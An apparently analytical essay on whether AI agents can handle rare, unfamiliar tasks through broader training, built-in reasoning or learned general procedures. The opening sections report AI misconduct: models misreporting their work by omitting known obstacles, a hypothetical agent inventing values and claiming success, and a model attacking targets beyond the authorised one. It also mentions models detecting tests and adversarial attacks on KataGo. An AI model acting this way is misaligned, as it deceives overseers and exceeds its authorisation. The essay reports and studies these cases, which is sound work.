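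A third comparison, closer to the question of stopping, comes from a test that OpenAI built in response to a real incident. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible computer security tasks and checked whether they attacked anything beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A later revision of the system card notes that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

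Like their predecessor, the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 did well in most tests of agent work. But according to the system card, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported the increase in two tests and gave a missing file as an example of an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

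Suppose an agent cannot open the file that lists the Contoso Identity fields, so it fills in plausible values and reports that the connection is ready. The agent needs to tell the engineer about the obstacle. A better signal of unfamiliarity would not help, because the agent has already met the obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced such failures to report, which suggests that the models could have reported the obstacles but often did not.

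### Whether better incentives would be enough

Some of this evidence supports the reply that confabulation comes from bad incentives, which developers can correct without building general reasoning into an agent. Models often have a usable signal but fail to act on it, and instructions alone can change their behavior. Direct training also seems to help. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reducing hallucination was a core aim of training, and the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

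The reply is probably right about many ordinary factual questions, because a model can decline to give a stranger's birthday without sophisticated reasoning. It is less convincing for rare tasks, because developers teach abstention with examples that also have limited coverage. An agent may learn to decline questions about obscure people and still fail to notice that a familiar-looking request involves an unfamiliar library. Deciding when to decline can also become harder as an agent learns more. An agent that knows nothing about certificates can decline every request about them, but one that knows 300 similar libraries has to work out whether its knowledge applies to the next. The omissions by GPT-6.2 also show that an improvement in one release may not extend to the next.

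Even perfect abstention would not enable an agent to do the task. In the earlier example, unseen kinds made up 1% of requests and caused about 96% of the harm. If the agent stopped in nine out of ten of the unseen cases it would otherwise get wrong, and stopping itself did no harm, total harm would fall by about 87%, but the number of completed tasks would stay the same. This is a large gain if a person can take over, but the coverage, built-in and learned-procedure views also address how to get the remaining work done.

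An agent with tools can also investigate before deciding whether to answer. Suppose a wrong answer loses three points, as before, and the agent's first guess about Contoso Identity has a 30% chance of being right. Submitting the guess is worth −1.8 points on average, and stopping is worth zero. If reading the documentation and running a test loses 0.1 points and raises the chance of being right to 95%, investigating is worth 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average. A scoring rule can make investigating the most attractive option, but the agent also has to know which test to run and how to interpret the result. If a badly chosen test raises the chance only to 60%, the agent should still stop, which leaves it with −0.1 points.

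## The case for covering rare tasks with more training

Investigating an unfamiliar library takes time and can fail, whereas an agent that has trained on the library can usually write the code directly. Supporters of the coverage view want agents to handle as many tasks as possible this way, and they have several reasons to think training can achieve this. Rare tasks mostly use skills that other tasks also need. Performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. Developers can turn failures found in use into new training tasks. Finally, general methods that benefit from more computing power have tended to outperform hand-designed reasoning.

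### Skills in order of need

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an account of how training comes to cover increasingly rare tasks. They suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate units, such as knowing a single fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. In their model, a network either has or lacks each unit, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first.

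The mathematics is the same as for Hutter's learner, with a = α + 1, except that the network needs τ examples of a skill instead of one. With D training examples, it learns the skills whose frequency is above about τ/D. The number of skills learned, n, grows as D^(1/(α+1)). The remaining error is proportional to n^(−α), so it falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average error fell smoothly. For this value of α, the formulas imply that training on ten times as much data lets a network learn about five times as many skills and removes about half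 of the remaining error.

Language models seem to have a much longer tail of rare skills. In Pythia, a family of open models, error fell with model size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083. If the formula for data also holds, ten times as much data would teach about eight times as many skills but remove only about 16% of the remaining error, because most of the new skills would be so rare.

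The evidence that real language models work this way is weak. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions from the smallest Pythia model, grouped them by which weights mattered for each, and treated every group as a skill. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Models also improved gradually on most words as they grew, so either most words depend on many skills or the skills are not really separate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also points out that when the exponent of the skill frequencies is exactly 1, the theory predicts no power-law improvement with model size, which disagrees with observations.

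If the theory is roughly right, a network may show no progress on a rare skill until it has seen enough examples and then learn it suddenly, so failure today is poor evidence of a permanent limit. It would also mean that developers can help a network learn a rare skill by adding examples of it to the training data. Suppose one example in ten million needs a certain skill, and the network needs 100 such examples to learn it. A developer would have to collect about a billion random examples to find those 100, but could write them deliberately instead.

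The theory treats skills as independent, so it leaves out the premise that tasks share structure. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) added that premise in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They give each skill a priority of p/κ, where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. For example, computing x^8 is much easier to learn for a network that can already square numbers, because squaring three times gives the answer. A network can therefore learn a rare skill early if it can build most of that skill from common ones.

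But shared structure helps only if the network learns the shared part. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on artificial functions, some basic and others combining the basic ones. The networks learned the basic functions first when the combined ones were only slightly more frequent in training, but when the combined ones were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of them directly, as shortcuts. A developer who wants broad coverage therefore has to train the network on the parts of tasks as well as the whole tasks.

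### How developers extend coverage

Developers can extend coverage by varying a simulated setting. A driving simulator can change the weather, the road surface and the behaviour of other cars in every run, producing combinations that a fleet of real cars might take years to encounter. For agents that use computers, developers build reinforcement-learning environments, each with a task, a place to act (such as a copy of a website or a code repository) and an automatic check that determines the reward.

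A program or another model can then generate many versions of each task, and the automatic check can help remove broken ones. For example, Zhang and colleagues generated practice programs for private libraries.

Once an agent is in use, its failures show which tasks its training didn't cover. Developers look for what the failures have in common, create tasks that need the missing skill and train the model on them. They then test it on similar tasks it has not practised, and on old tasks, because new training can damage earlier abilities. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the AI researcher Khurram Javed described a similar cycle at Cursor, which makes coding tools. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete feature and updates the model in one large batch.

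Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, measured how much a small amount of targeted training data helps. They translated 227 hard programming problems into Gleam and MoonBit, two languages too new to appear much in the models' training data. Four models, including GPT-4o, solved 59% to 89% of the problems in Python and Java, but at most 1% in the new languages. The researchers then trained open models further on the public code they could find, from 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit ones. The success rate rose to about 15%. It passed 25% when they also added the difference in weights between the original model and a version that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

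That is a large gain from a small collection of code, although the same four models solved 27% to 84% of the problems in less common but established languages such as Lua and Racket. The models are also old now. A private library has less to learn than a whole language, but a company may have very little code that uses the library.

Javed objects that people have to keep the cycle going. Engineers build a driving simulator, find that it differs from real roads, and repair it, often several times. For a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, someone would have to understand the problem before they could generate the right practice data. A batch of data from thousands of users also does little for one user with unusual needs, such as an engineer at Contoso.

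The cycle also depends on someone noticing the failure. A call to Contoso Identity that grants too much access may pass every test and never be flagged for fixing. If a failure comes from a task that will never recur, training on it is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's performance on other tasks.

### Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*

The coverage view takes its historical premise largely from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computing power have outperformed methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games they played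 against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

Sutton argues that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up computation. This is a good argument against writing special rules for every field, such as a script that works only for libraries that exchange certificates.

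Sutton's essay is a much weaker argument against built-in procedures in general. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and search is a form of run-time inference that designers can write into a system. Sutton notes that learning did not play a big role in the 1997 chess program. He also recommends building in "only the meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity, which is close to what supporters of the built-in view propose. Even the successful vision networks kept some designed structure, including convolution, which applies the same operation across a whole picture. Supporters of the built-in view can therefore cite the essay too, as long as the procedure they want to build in is general.

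Sutton has since questioned whether language models follow the lesson. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he described them as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because training on the internet allowed enormous scaling but the internet is finite. He called using synthetic data (training examples generated by a program or model) "a big mistake".

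His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance, so the agent has to keep learning while it works. He told Patel that a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues whom no training could have anticipated. This is a strong objection to covering every task in training, but it doesn't settle how much of the world an agent needs to know for a given job.

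Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70, so neither side can treat it as a law. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the question because they founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually.

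### Shrinking tails and human novelty

Supporters of the coverage view can also point out that much of the practical progress in AI has come from models learning to do most of what were once unsolved, and increasingly rare, kinds of task. An agent also does not need to handle every rare task to be useful. When a task comes up once in a thousand hours of work, it may be cheaper to give it to a person than to pay for the many attempts a model would need to learn to do it reliably.

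They add that people themselves seldom do anything truly out of distribution. Most work relies on concepts and methods that someone else taught, which make otherwise new problems familiar. Students who have written only three-paragraph essays often struggle with their first long paper, and a small child can take weeks to learn to match shapes to holes. Even scientists may come up with a new concept only a few times in their lives. If ordinary jobs almost never require a new concept, an agent with broad enough training could match most people without being fully general.

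This argument is persuasive about how rarely people invent concepts, but people also learn existing concepts from very few examples. An engineer new to Contoso Identity may become competent with it in an afternoon, partly by learning from the task itself. If a model needs thousands of examples to reach the same level, the comparison with people gives the coverage view little support. The quantisation model also predicts the record of steady progress for a very long tail, where a model can learn many more skills while its overall error falls slowly. An agent can hand a rare task to a person only if it recognises that it needs help.

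### Accuracy on rare facts and pictures

Researchers have measured how much models depend on repetition, mostly for facts and pictures. In the best-known study of facts, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

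Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions were probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents in the first training run, which suggests that the documents themselves had made the model more accurate.

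More of the same data would have helped little, because the researchers found that the same facts were common or rare in all five large text collections they compared. Larger models did better, but by extrapolation, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts, over five million times as many as the largest one had. That figure assumes that developers change only the model's size, so it is better read as a measure of how slowly increasing size alone improved results than as a forecast.

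Image models gave a similar result. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images, and counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in their training data. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by a fixed factor. For instance, if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about ten more. The pattern also held for a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets.

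Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. But the gap narrowed among larger models, which gives some support to the coverage view.

Newer studies still find that frequency affects accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with public training data are more accurate about things that appear more often in that data. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper about copyright, Llama 3.1 70B wrote biographies with a substantially lower share of correct claims when the subject was obscure.

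The link between how often a fact appears in training and whether a model learns it is looser than a fixed threshold would imply. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what a small language model knew at intervals during training. In some intervals, the model learned facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count exposures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on long-tail questions, used counts from a public text collection and cautions that these show only associations.

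These studies make it expensive to store every rare fact in a model's weights. They are less informative about skills that many tasks share.

### Documentation in place of training

A model may not need to store rare facts if it can look them up. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with the GPT-Neo models. The models did best on the rarest facts, as people did, when given the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. They no longer did badly on rare facts when given three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search, although the search was slightly worse at finding those facts.

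Looking up a fact is easier than learning to work in an unfamiliar system. In the Gleam and MoonBit experiments, further training raised scores more than putting worked examples or passages of documentation in the prompt. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems in each of five deliberately strange languages, with full documentation in the prompt. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the strange languages, even after several rounds of feedback from running its code. Three worked examples added less than one percentage point on average.

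Those languages are awkward by design, so rarity explains only part of the gap. Current agents can also do better than the low scores suggest. In later tests by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, the strongest agent solved nearly all of the Brainfuck problems using tools. Both the models and their working conditions had changed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

If agents can look things up, developers don't need training examples for every private library, but they do need to teach agents to find documentation, apply it and check the result. These skills are useful in many tasks, so under the quantisation model, a network should learn them long before it learns the field names of Contoso Identity. The task is harder when a library's documentation is missing or wrong, because the agent has to work out how the library behaves by experimenting. The coverage view then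 depends on the assumption that the agent learned how to do this by practising on other systems.

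## The case for building general reasoning in

Supporters of the built-in view would design an agent's method for investigating unfamiliar systems themselves instead of relying on practice to teach it. Training would supply the knowledge the method uses. These supporters agree that reproducing likely actions or words is not enough for unfamiliar tasks, but disagree about how much designers should build in.

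### Pattern recognition and models of the world

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two accounts of learning. In pattern recognition, a learner finds features that go with a label or a high reward across many examples. In model-building, the learner works out what causes what, and uses that model to explain what it sees, imagine alternatives and plan. For example, a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen seeks rewards and avoids harm. The child can then infer which objects are good or bad, and so learns the game faster.

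A model of this kind helps with new tasks because much of it stays true when the task changes. A learned policy may have no such knowledge to reuse. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) cites an experiment on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Moving the paddle up by a few pixels drastically lowered the scores of networks that had learned the game from reward.

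Marcus's simplest example is a function that returns its input unchanged. A basic neural network trains on binary numbers that all end in 0, so that 1010 gives 1010. When it receives 1111, it typically returns 1110, because it learned each output digit separately and the last digit had always been 0. The training data fits both "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0", but people immediately prefer the first. A programmer would write f(x) = x, which works for any number. Marcus argues that reliable generalisation needs such *symbol manipulation*, meaning operations on variables that can stand for any member of a class.

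Some of Marcus's other evidence is out of date. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, failed to track where someone had left their dry cleaning, and he predicted that systems without explicit models of the world would keep failing in this way. Current language models seldom make such simple mistakes, so the prediction was too strong. However, many current agents also manipulate symbols through their tools by writing and running programs, such as the Python program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to generate Brainfuck code.

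### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

A high score on a familiar task is poor evidence that a system can learn a new one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can produce skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a table could store a good action for each of a vast number of game positions and treat any new position like the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike the stored ones.

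Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from its training. Roughly, each task contributes

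skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The last three quantities are shares of the information in a solution. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 100 bits long. If someone with a copy of the untrained system would need 60 more bits to specify that program, the system's priors are 0.4. If training supplies another 20 bits of relevant information, its experience is 0.2. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training case right. If that is 0.3 and the skill is 1, the task contributes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A rival system whose designers wrote in nearly the whole solution might have priors of 0.9, experience of 0.05 and a difficulty of 0.05. For the same skill, the task would then contribute only about 0.05.

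No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems. It also counts against much of what designers build in, since a script written specially for Contoso Identity raises an agent's skill but not its ability to learn the next library. Chollet wants tests of "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. A built-in procedure has to pass such tests to count as general.

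Critics have questioned how much the definition covers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skill efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on the definition may measure only aptitude at one kind of abstract puzzle. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, with about three examples of each rule. In 2019, he thought no existing machine-learning technique could tackle it, but trained models have since solved many of the puzzles.

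Learning efficiency also matters less to users than to researchers. An agent that had to practise on a thousand libraries before it could investigate the next one would be a slow learner by Chollet's measure, but the engineer at Contoso would still find it useful.

### What designers should supply

Chollet wants designers to hard-code a short list of assumptions from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth. According to the theory, infants expect objects to persist and to move as wholes, expect some objects to be agents with goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry.

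Marcus would start by building in frameworks for time, space and causality, and sees no reason to keep the list short. He and two colleagues wrote general axioms about containers, including one stating that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. From these, a program might derive that water in a kettle with its lid on can leave only through the spout, even if the kettle has an unfamiliar shape. He points out that designers already build convolution into vision networks, and thinks they should ask which further assumptions would help learning most.

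Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, is a warning about relying on hand-written knowledge. Its engineers wrote common-sense facts in formal logic. Marcus praises its sophisticated inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but engineers first had to translate the story into logic by hand, and few real problems come in that form. Hand-written knowledge also has a long-tail problem, because engineers' time limits how many rare cases it can cover, just as training data does for learned agents.

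Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a different approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Designers would supply the system's overall structure, and a network would learn most of its knowledge of the world from observation. One module, the world model, predicts the results of possible actions. Another scores how bad each predicted result is, and a planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total score. LeCun wanted the planner to use the same mathematics that trains neural networks as far as possible, so he gave logical symbols a much smaller role than Marcus did.

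Lake and colleagues call an understanding of objects and of other people's goals "start-up software" because infants have it early, but they leave open whether infants are born with it or learn it. They also expect that future networks could learn more of this structure from related tasks. Their paper therefore supports the claim that an agent needs models of the world more strongly than it supports the claim that designers must build them in. Someone who holds the learned-procedure view could accept most of the paper.

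### One procedure, step by step

*Program induction* is a search for programs that would have produced what an agent has observed. Chollet suggested it for ARC, with a small programming language whose basic operations are the Core Knowledge assumptions. The same idea can work for a software library, for example if Contoso Identity refuses some requests for a session and the documentation does not explain why.

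1. **Represent the situation.** The agent records each past request in terms its rules can use, such as which fields the request contained, whether both services run in the same environment, and how old the certificate was.
2. **Propose rules.** It generates short programs that predict whether the library will accept a request, and discards any that contradict the record. Suppose three remain. Rule A accepts every request with all the required fields. Rule B also requires both services to be in the same environment. Rule C adds to B that the certificate must be less than 30 days old.
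3. **Score the rules.** Each rule gets a weight of 2^(−length), with its length in bits. If the rules are 5, 8 and 12 bits long, the weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 128 to 16 to 1. Dividing by the total of 145 gives about 88%, 11% and 1%.
4. **Test them by acting.** The agent looks for a request about which the rules disagree. With a new certificate and services in different environments, A predicts acceptance, while B and C predict refusal. If the library refuses, A drops out, and B and C now have 94% and 6%. Next, the agent tries an old certificate within one environment. If the library refuses again, only C survives.
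5. **Plan with the survivors.** The agent uses Rule C to predict the result of each possible plan. It chooses to move one service and renew the certificate before asking for a session.

The order of the tests matters. If the agent had tried the old certificate first, Rules A and B would both have predicted acceptance, so by its own weights the agent would have had only a 1% chance of learning anything. If the library also failed at random, a single refusal would not rule out A. The agent would then multiply each rule's weight by the probability of the observed result under that rule.

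Rule C survived the tests although it began with a weight of only 1%, so acting on the 88% favourite would have been a mistake. The weights are a starting point for investigation. If the tests refute every rule, this shows that the agent does not yet understand the library and has to propose more rules. An ordinary policy provides no such warning.

A preference for short rules can mislead. Chollet describes a program that must label points on a line. It learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The short rule "true if x is above 0" fits both points but gives the wrong answer for −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A rule only long enough to cover past cases may leave out information that later cases need, so Chollet did not expect picking the simplest program to be enough to solve ARC.

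### A new model for each situation

Program induction needs a source of plausible rules, and a language model can provide one. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, called a Model Synthesis Architecture. Older probabilistic models reason consistently, but only about the variables their designers included. In the new system, a language model writes a small probabilistic model for each situation, and a general algorithm does the inference.

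Wong and colleagues tested it on stories about informal sports tournaments. Each story reports who beat whom, then asks how strong certain athletes are, how well they performed in a particular match and who would win a new one. In one story about tug-of-war, an athlete called Kay wins the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle. The system works in four stages:

- The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translates each observation and question into a line of code. The code may use a function such as "pulled a muscle in this match" before anything defines it.
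- The model describes the relevant causes in ordinary language, for instance that an injury reduces strength in later matches, and lists which quantities depend on which. It writes eight versions, scores them and keeps the best.
- It turns the description into a program that draws a random strength for each athlete and a random effort for each match, then calculates the winners.
- A standard algorithm runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the reported results, and answers the questions from the rest.

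The designed final stage keeps the answers consistent with one another. If a strong athlete loses once after several wins, then in most runs of the program that match these results, the athlete is still strong but made little effort in that match. When the language model answered without a program, a single upset often cancelled or reversed its view of which athlete was faster.

The researchers compared the system with people in three experiments. In the first, 78 people judged stories with detailed background information, and in the second, 80 people judged stories that left most of it out. In the third, 20 people judged stories with new details that other participants had invented, such as an energy drink or an injury. The system's answers matched people's about as closely as two halves of the human group matched each other. They were generally closer to people's answers than those the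 same language model gave directly or after reasoning in words. This advantage was largest for the invented details, as the built-in view predicts, but it disappeared in stories about the biathlon.

These results measure resemblance to people, not correctness. The third experiment was also small. It used nine stories, and the researchers selected the added details from 81 suggestions. Wong and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, which they expected to do better both alone and as the part of the system that writes the programs.

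The system also struggled to invent concepts. It could not properly represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it an example that involved the order of events. The inference algorithm works for any program, but the system can reason only about what the language model writes into the program.

### Tasks that stored responses cannot solve

Supporters of built-in search can point to tasks that seem impossible without it. One example is a game that starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds A or B to the end, and the computer replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled version calculated by the standard function SHA-256. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1.

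Cryptographers designed the function so that similar inputs give unrelated outputs. A policy that relies on patterns therefore wins only about half the time, and there are far too many starting strings to store an answer for each. A player who can calculate hashes tests a sequence of ten choices and tries another if it fails. Each sequence has about a 50% chance of winning, so finding a winning one takes two attempts, or 20 hashes, on average.

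Searching further ahead helps if two players take turns and the second wants the final bit to be 0. The second player moves last, so they fail only if both final options give a 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Working backwards through all ten turns in the same way shows that the first player can force a win from only about 2% of starting strings. Examining every possibility takes 2,046 hashes, and a second player who does so can almost always win.

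The usual reply is that realistic tasks such as driving, programming and even Go contain regularities that a network can learn, whereas a hash function hides them. The example also depends on the game starting from different strings. If it always began with the same one, a table of 1,023 positions would be enough for perfect play.

The reply is fair for most of a familiar task, but an unfamiliar task may contain patterns that the agent has not learned yet. People who start a new kind of logic puzzle often try moves and go back when they fail. With practice, they recognise solutions almost at once, but they return to trial and error when they meet a new type of puzzle. Search may therefore be most useful before an agent has learned the patterns.

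The game is evidence that an agent needs run-time inference, which is also part of the learned-procedure view. It is weaker evidence that designers must build in a search procedure, because a trained coding agent could win without one by writing a short program that tries all the sequences.

### Search costs and missing concepts

The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit. There are 4,096 strings of 12 bits and about 1.1 trillion of 40 bits. A computer that checks a million strings a second needs a few milliseconds to check all the 12-bit strings and almost 13 days to check all the 40-bit ones. Inference can be slow even after a system has found a good model. If a program produces the results reported in a sports story once in a thousand runs, collecting 500 matching runs takes about half a million simulations. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in their third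 experiment partly for this reason.

Lake and colleagues also describe planning in complex models as slow, and suggest combining it with fast learned responses. A network can learn to predict the answers that slow inference would give, so the agent can skip the calculation in familiar cases. In unfamiliar cases, the agent must still do the full calculation or rely on a prediction that may be wrong.

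The language a system uses to write its rules matters just as much. Suppose the language has no term for "same environment", so Rule B takes 30 bits to express instead of 8. Rule B's weight then falls by a factor of 2^22, or about four million, and a search that starts with short rules may never reach it. In theory, switching general programming languages changes the length of any rule by at most a fixed amount, but when the agent has only a few observations, that amount can decide which rule it tries first.

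More built-in structure does not always help. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that explores unfamiliar games and writes programs to predict what will happen in them. When the researchers gave several versions of the agent the same record of exploration, the one that had to organise its program by type of object wrote more code but predicted less accurately than one that could link different objects freely. Many effects in the games involved several objects at once, so they did not fit into separate rules for each.

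### Search that relies on learned judgement

To reduce the computation that search requires, designers often use a trained network to suggest which options to examine and estimate how promising they are. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human Go players, combined a search through possible moves with networks that evaluated positions. Marcus notes that the networks played worse without the search.

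Even so, search did not make later Go programs reliable in unusual positions. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program of the same general type that plays far better than any human. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it usually beat KataGo by steering games into strange positions that KataGo misjudged. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Two years later, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences, including training on such positions, and found that newly trained opponents could still beat the defended programs.

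Go should be an easy case for built-in reasoning, because the program has the exact rules and can simulate any sequence of moves. But there are too many sequences to search them all, so the program relies on a neural network's estimate of who is winning. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions, searching a few moves deeper may only reach more positions that it misjudges. The built-in search then fails on rare positions because the network's training did not cover them well enough.

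LeCun's planner would face a similar problem. It picks the actions with the best predicted results, so it may favour situations where the world model overestimates those results. Real tests offer some protection, because Contoso Identity's response does not depend on what the agent's network predicted. But a test helps only if its result reveals the mistake and failure does little harm. A coding agent loses a few seconds when a request is refused, while KataGo's misjudgement may become clear only when the game is already lost.

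## The case that broad training produces general reasoning by itself

Supporters of the learned-procedure view expect broad training to produce run-time inference because, with enough kinds of task, one general method does better than a separate habit for each.

### One procedure or many habits

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an influential version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their main concern was safety, and they asked when training would produce a network that itself searches through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective inside the network. They called such a network, which is one kind of learned procedure, a *mesa-optimizer*.

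The work of finding a good policy can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the weights for each kind of task, or the network can do it when a task arrives.

Suppose that training can do P bits of work in total, and that there are N kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy. Let f(x) be the cost of producing a network that can do x bits of search at run time. Training spreads the remaining P − f(x) evenly over the N kinds, so each kind receives

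(P − f(x))/N + x.

All of x counts toward every kind of task, because the network can apply its whole ability to whichever task arrives. Raising x by one unit adds 1 to this total but subtracts about f′(x)/N through reduced tuning. The best x is therefore where f′(x) = N, if the budget covers it. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², then f′(x) = 2x, so the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 10.

| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Budget spent on the general procedure | Tuning per kind | Total per kind | Total per kind with no procedure |
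|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two kinds of task, a general procedure makes almost no difference. With 20 or more, it takes the whole budget.

An agent gets no tuning for a kind of task that was absent from training, so it can rely only on x. The agent trained on 20 kinds does much worse on each of them than the agent trained on two, but it brings ten times as much ability to a new kind.

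A bigger budget does not have the same effect. With P = 10,000 and ten kinds of task, the best x is still 5, and the other 9,975 bits go into tuning. In this example, more training on the same ten kinds of task improves the agent only on those ten.

### What the budget model assumes

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, one of which is that the kinds of task have nothing in common. If 20 kinds fell into two families, and tuning for one member of a family worked for all of them, training would be split only two ways and the best x would be 1. So the shared structure that helps training cover many rare tasks also reduces the pressure to produce a general procedure.

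The model also treats a bit of search at run time as equal to a bit of tuning, although search takes time on every task. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train AI models than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured stored responses. They expected any penalty on slow answers to favour stored responses too, and a memory for intermediate results to favour search. Current agents have more room for search, because many reason at length before they answer and can save notes and files.

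A more serious assumption is that training will find the best x. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which usually has to improve performance, but a search algorithm may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Suppose any procedure takes 60 bits to set up, so that f(x) = 60 + x² when x is above zero. With ten kinds of task, the best total with a procedure is 6.5 bits per kind, which is less than the 10 bits available without one. With 20 kinds, the best total is 6.3 bits with a procedure and 5 without, but a process that proceeds by small improvements may never build the procedure, because the 60 bits of setup bring no benefit by themselves.

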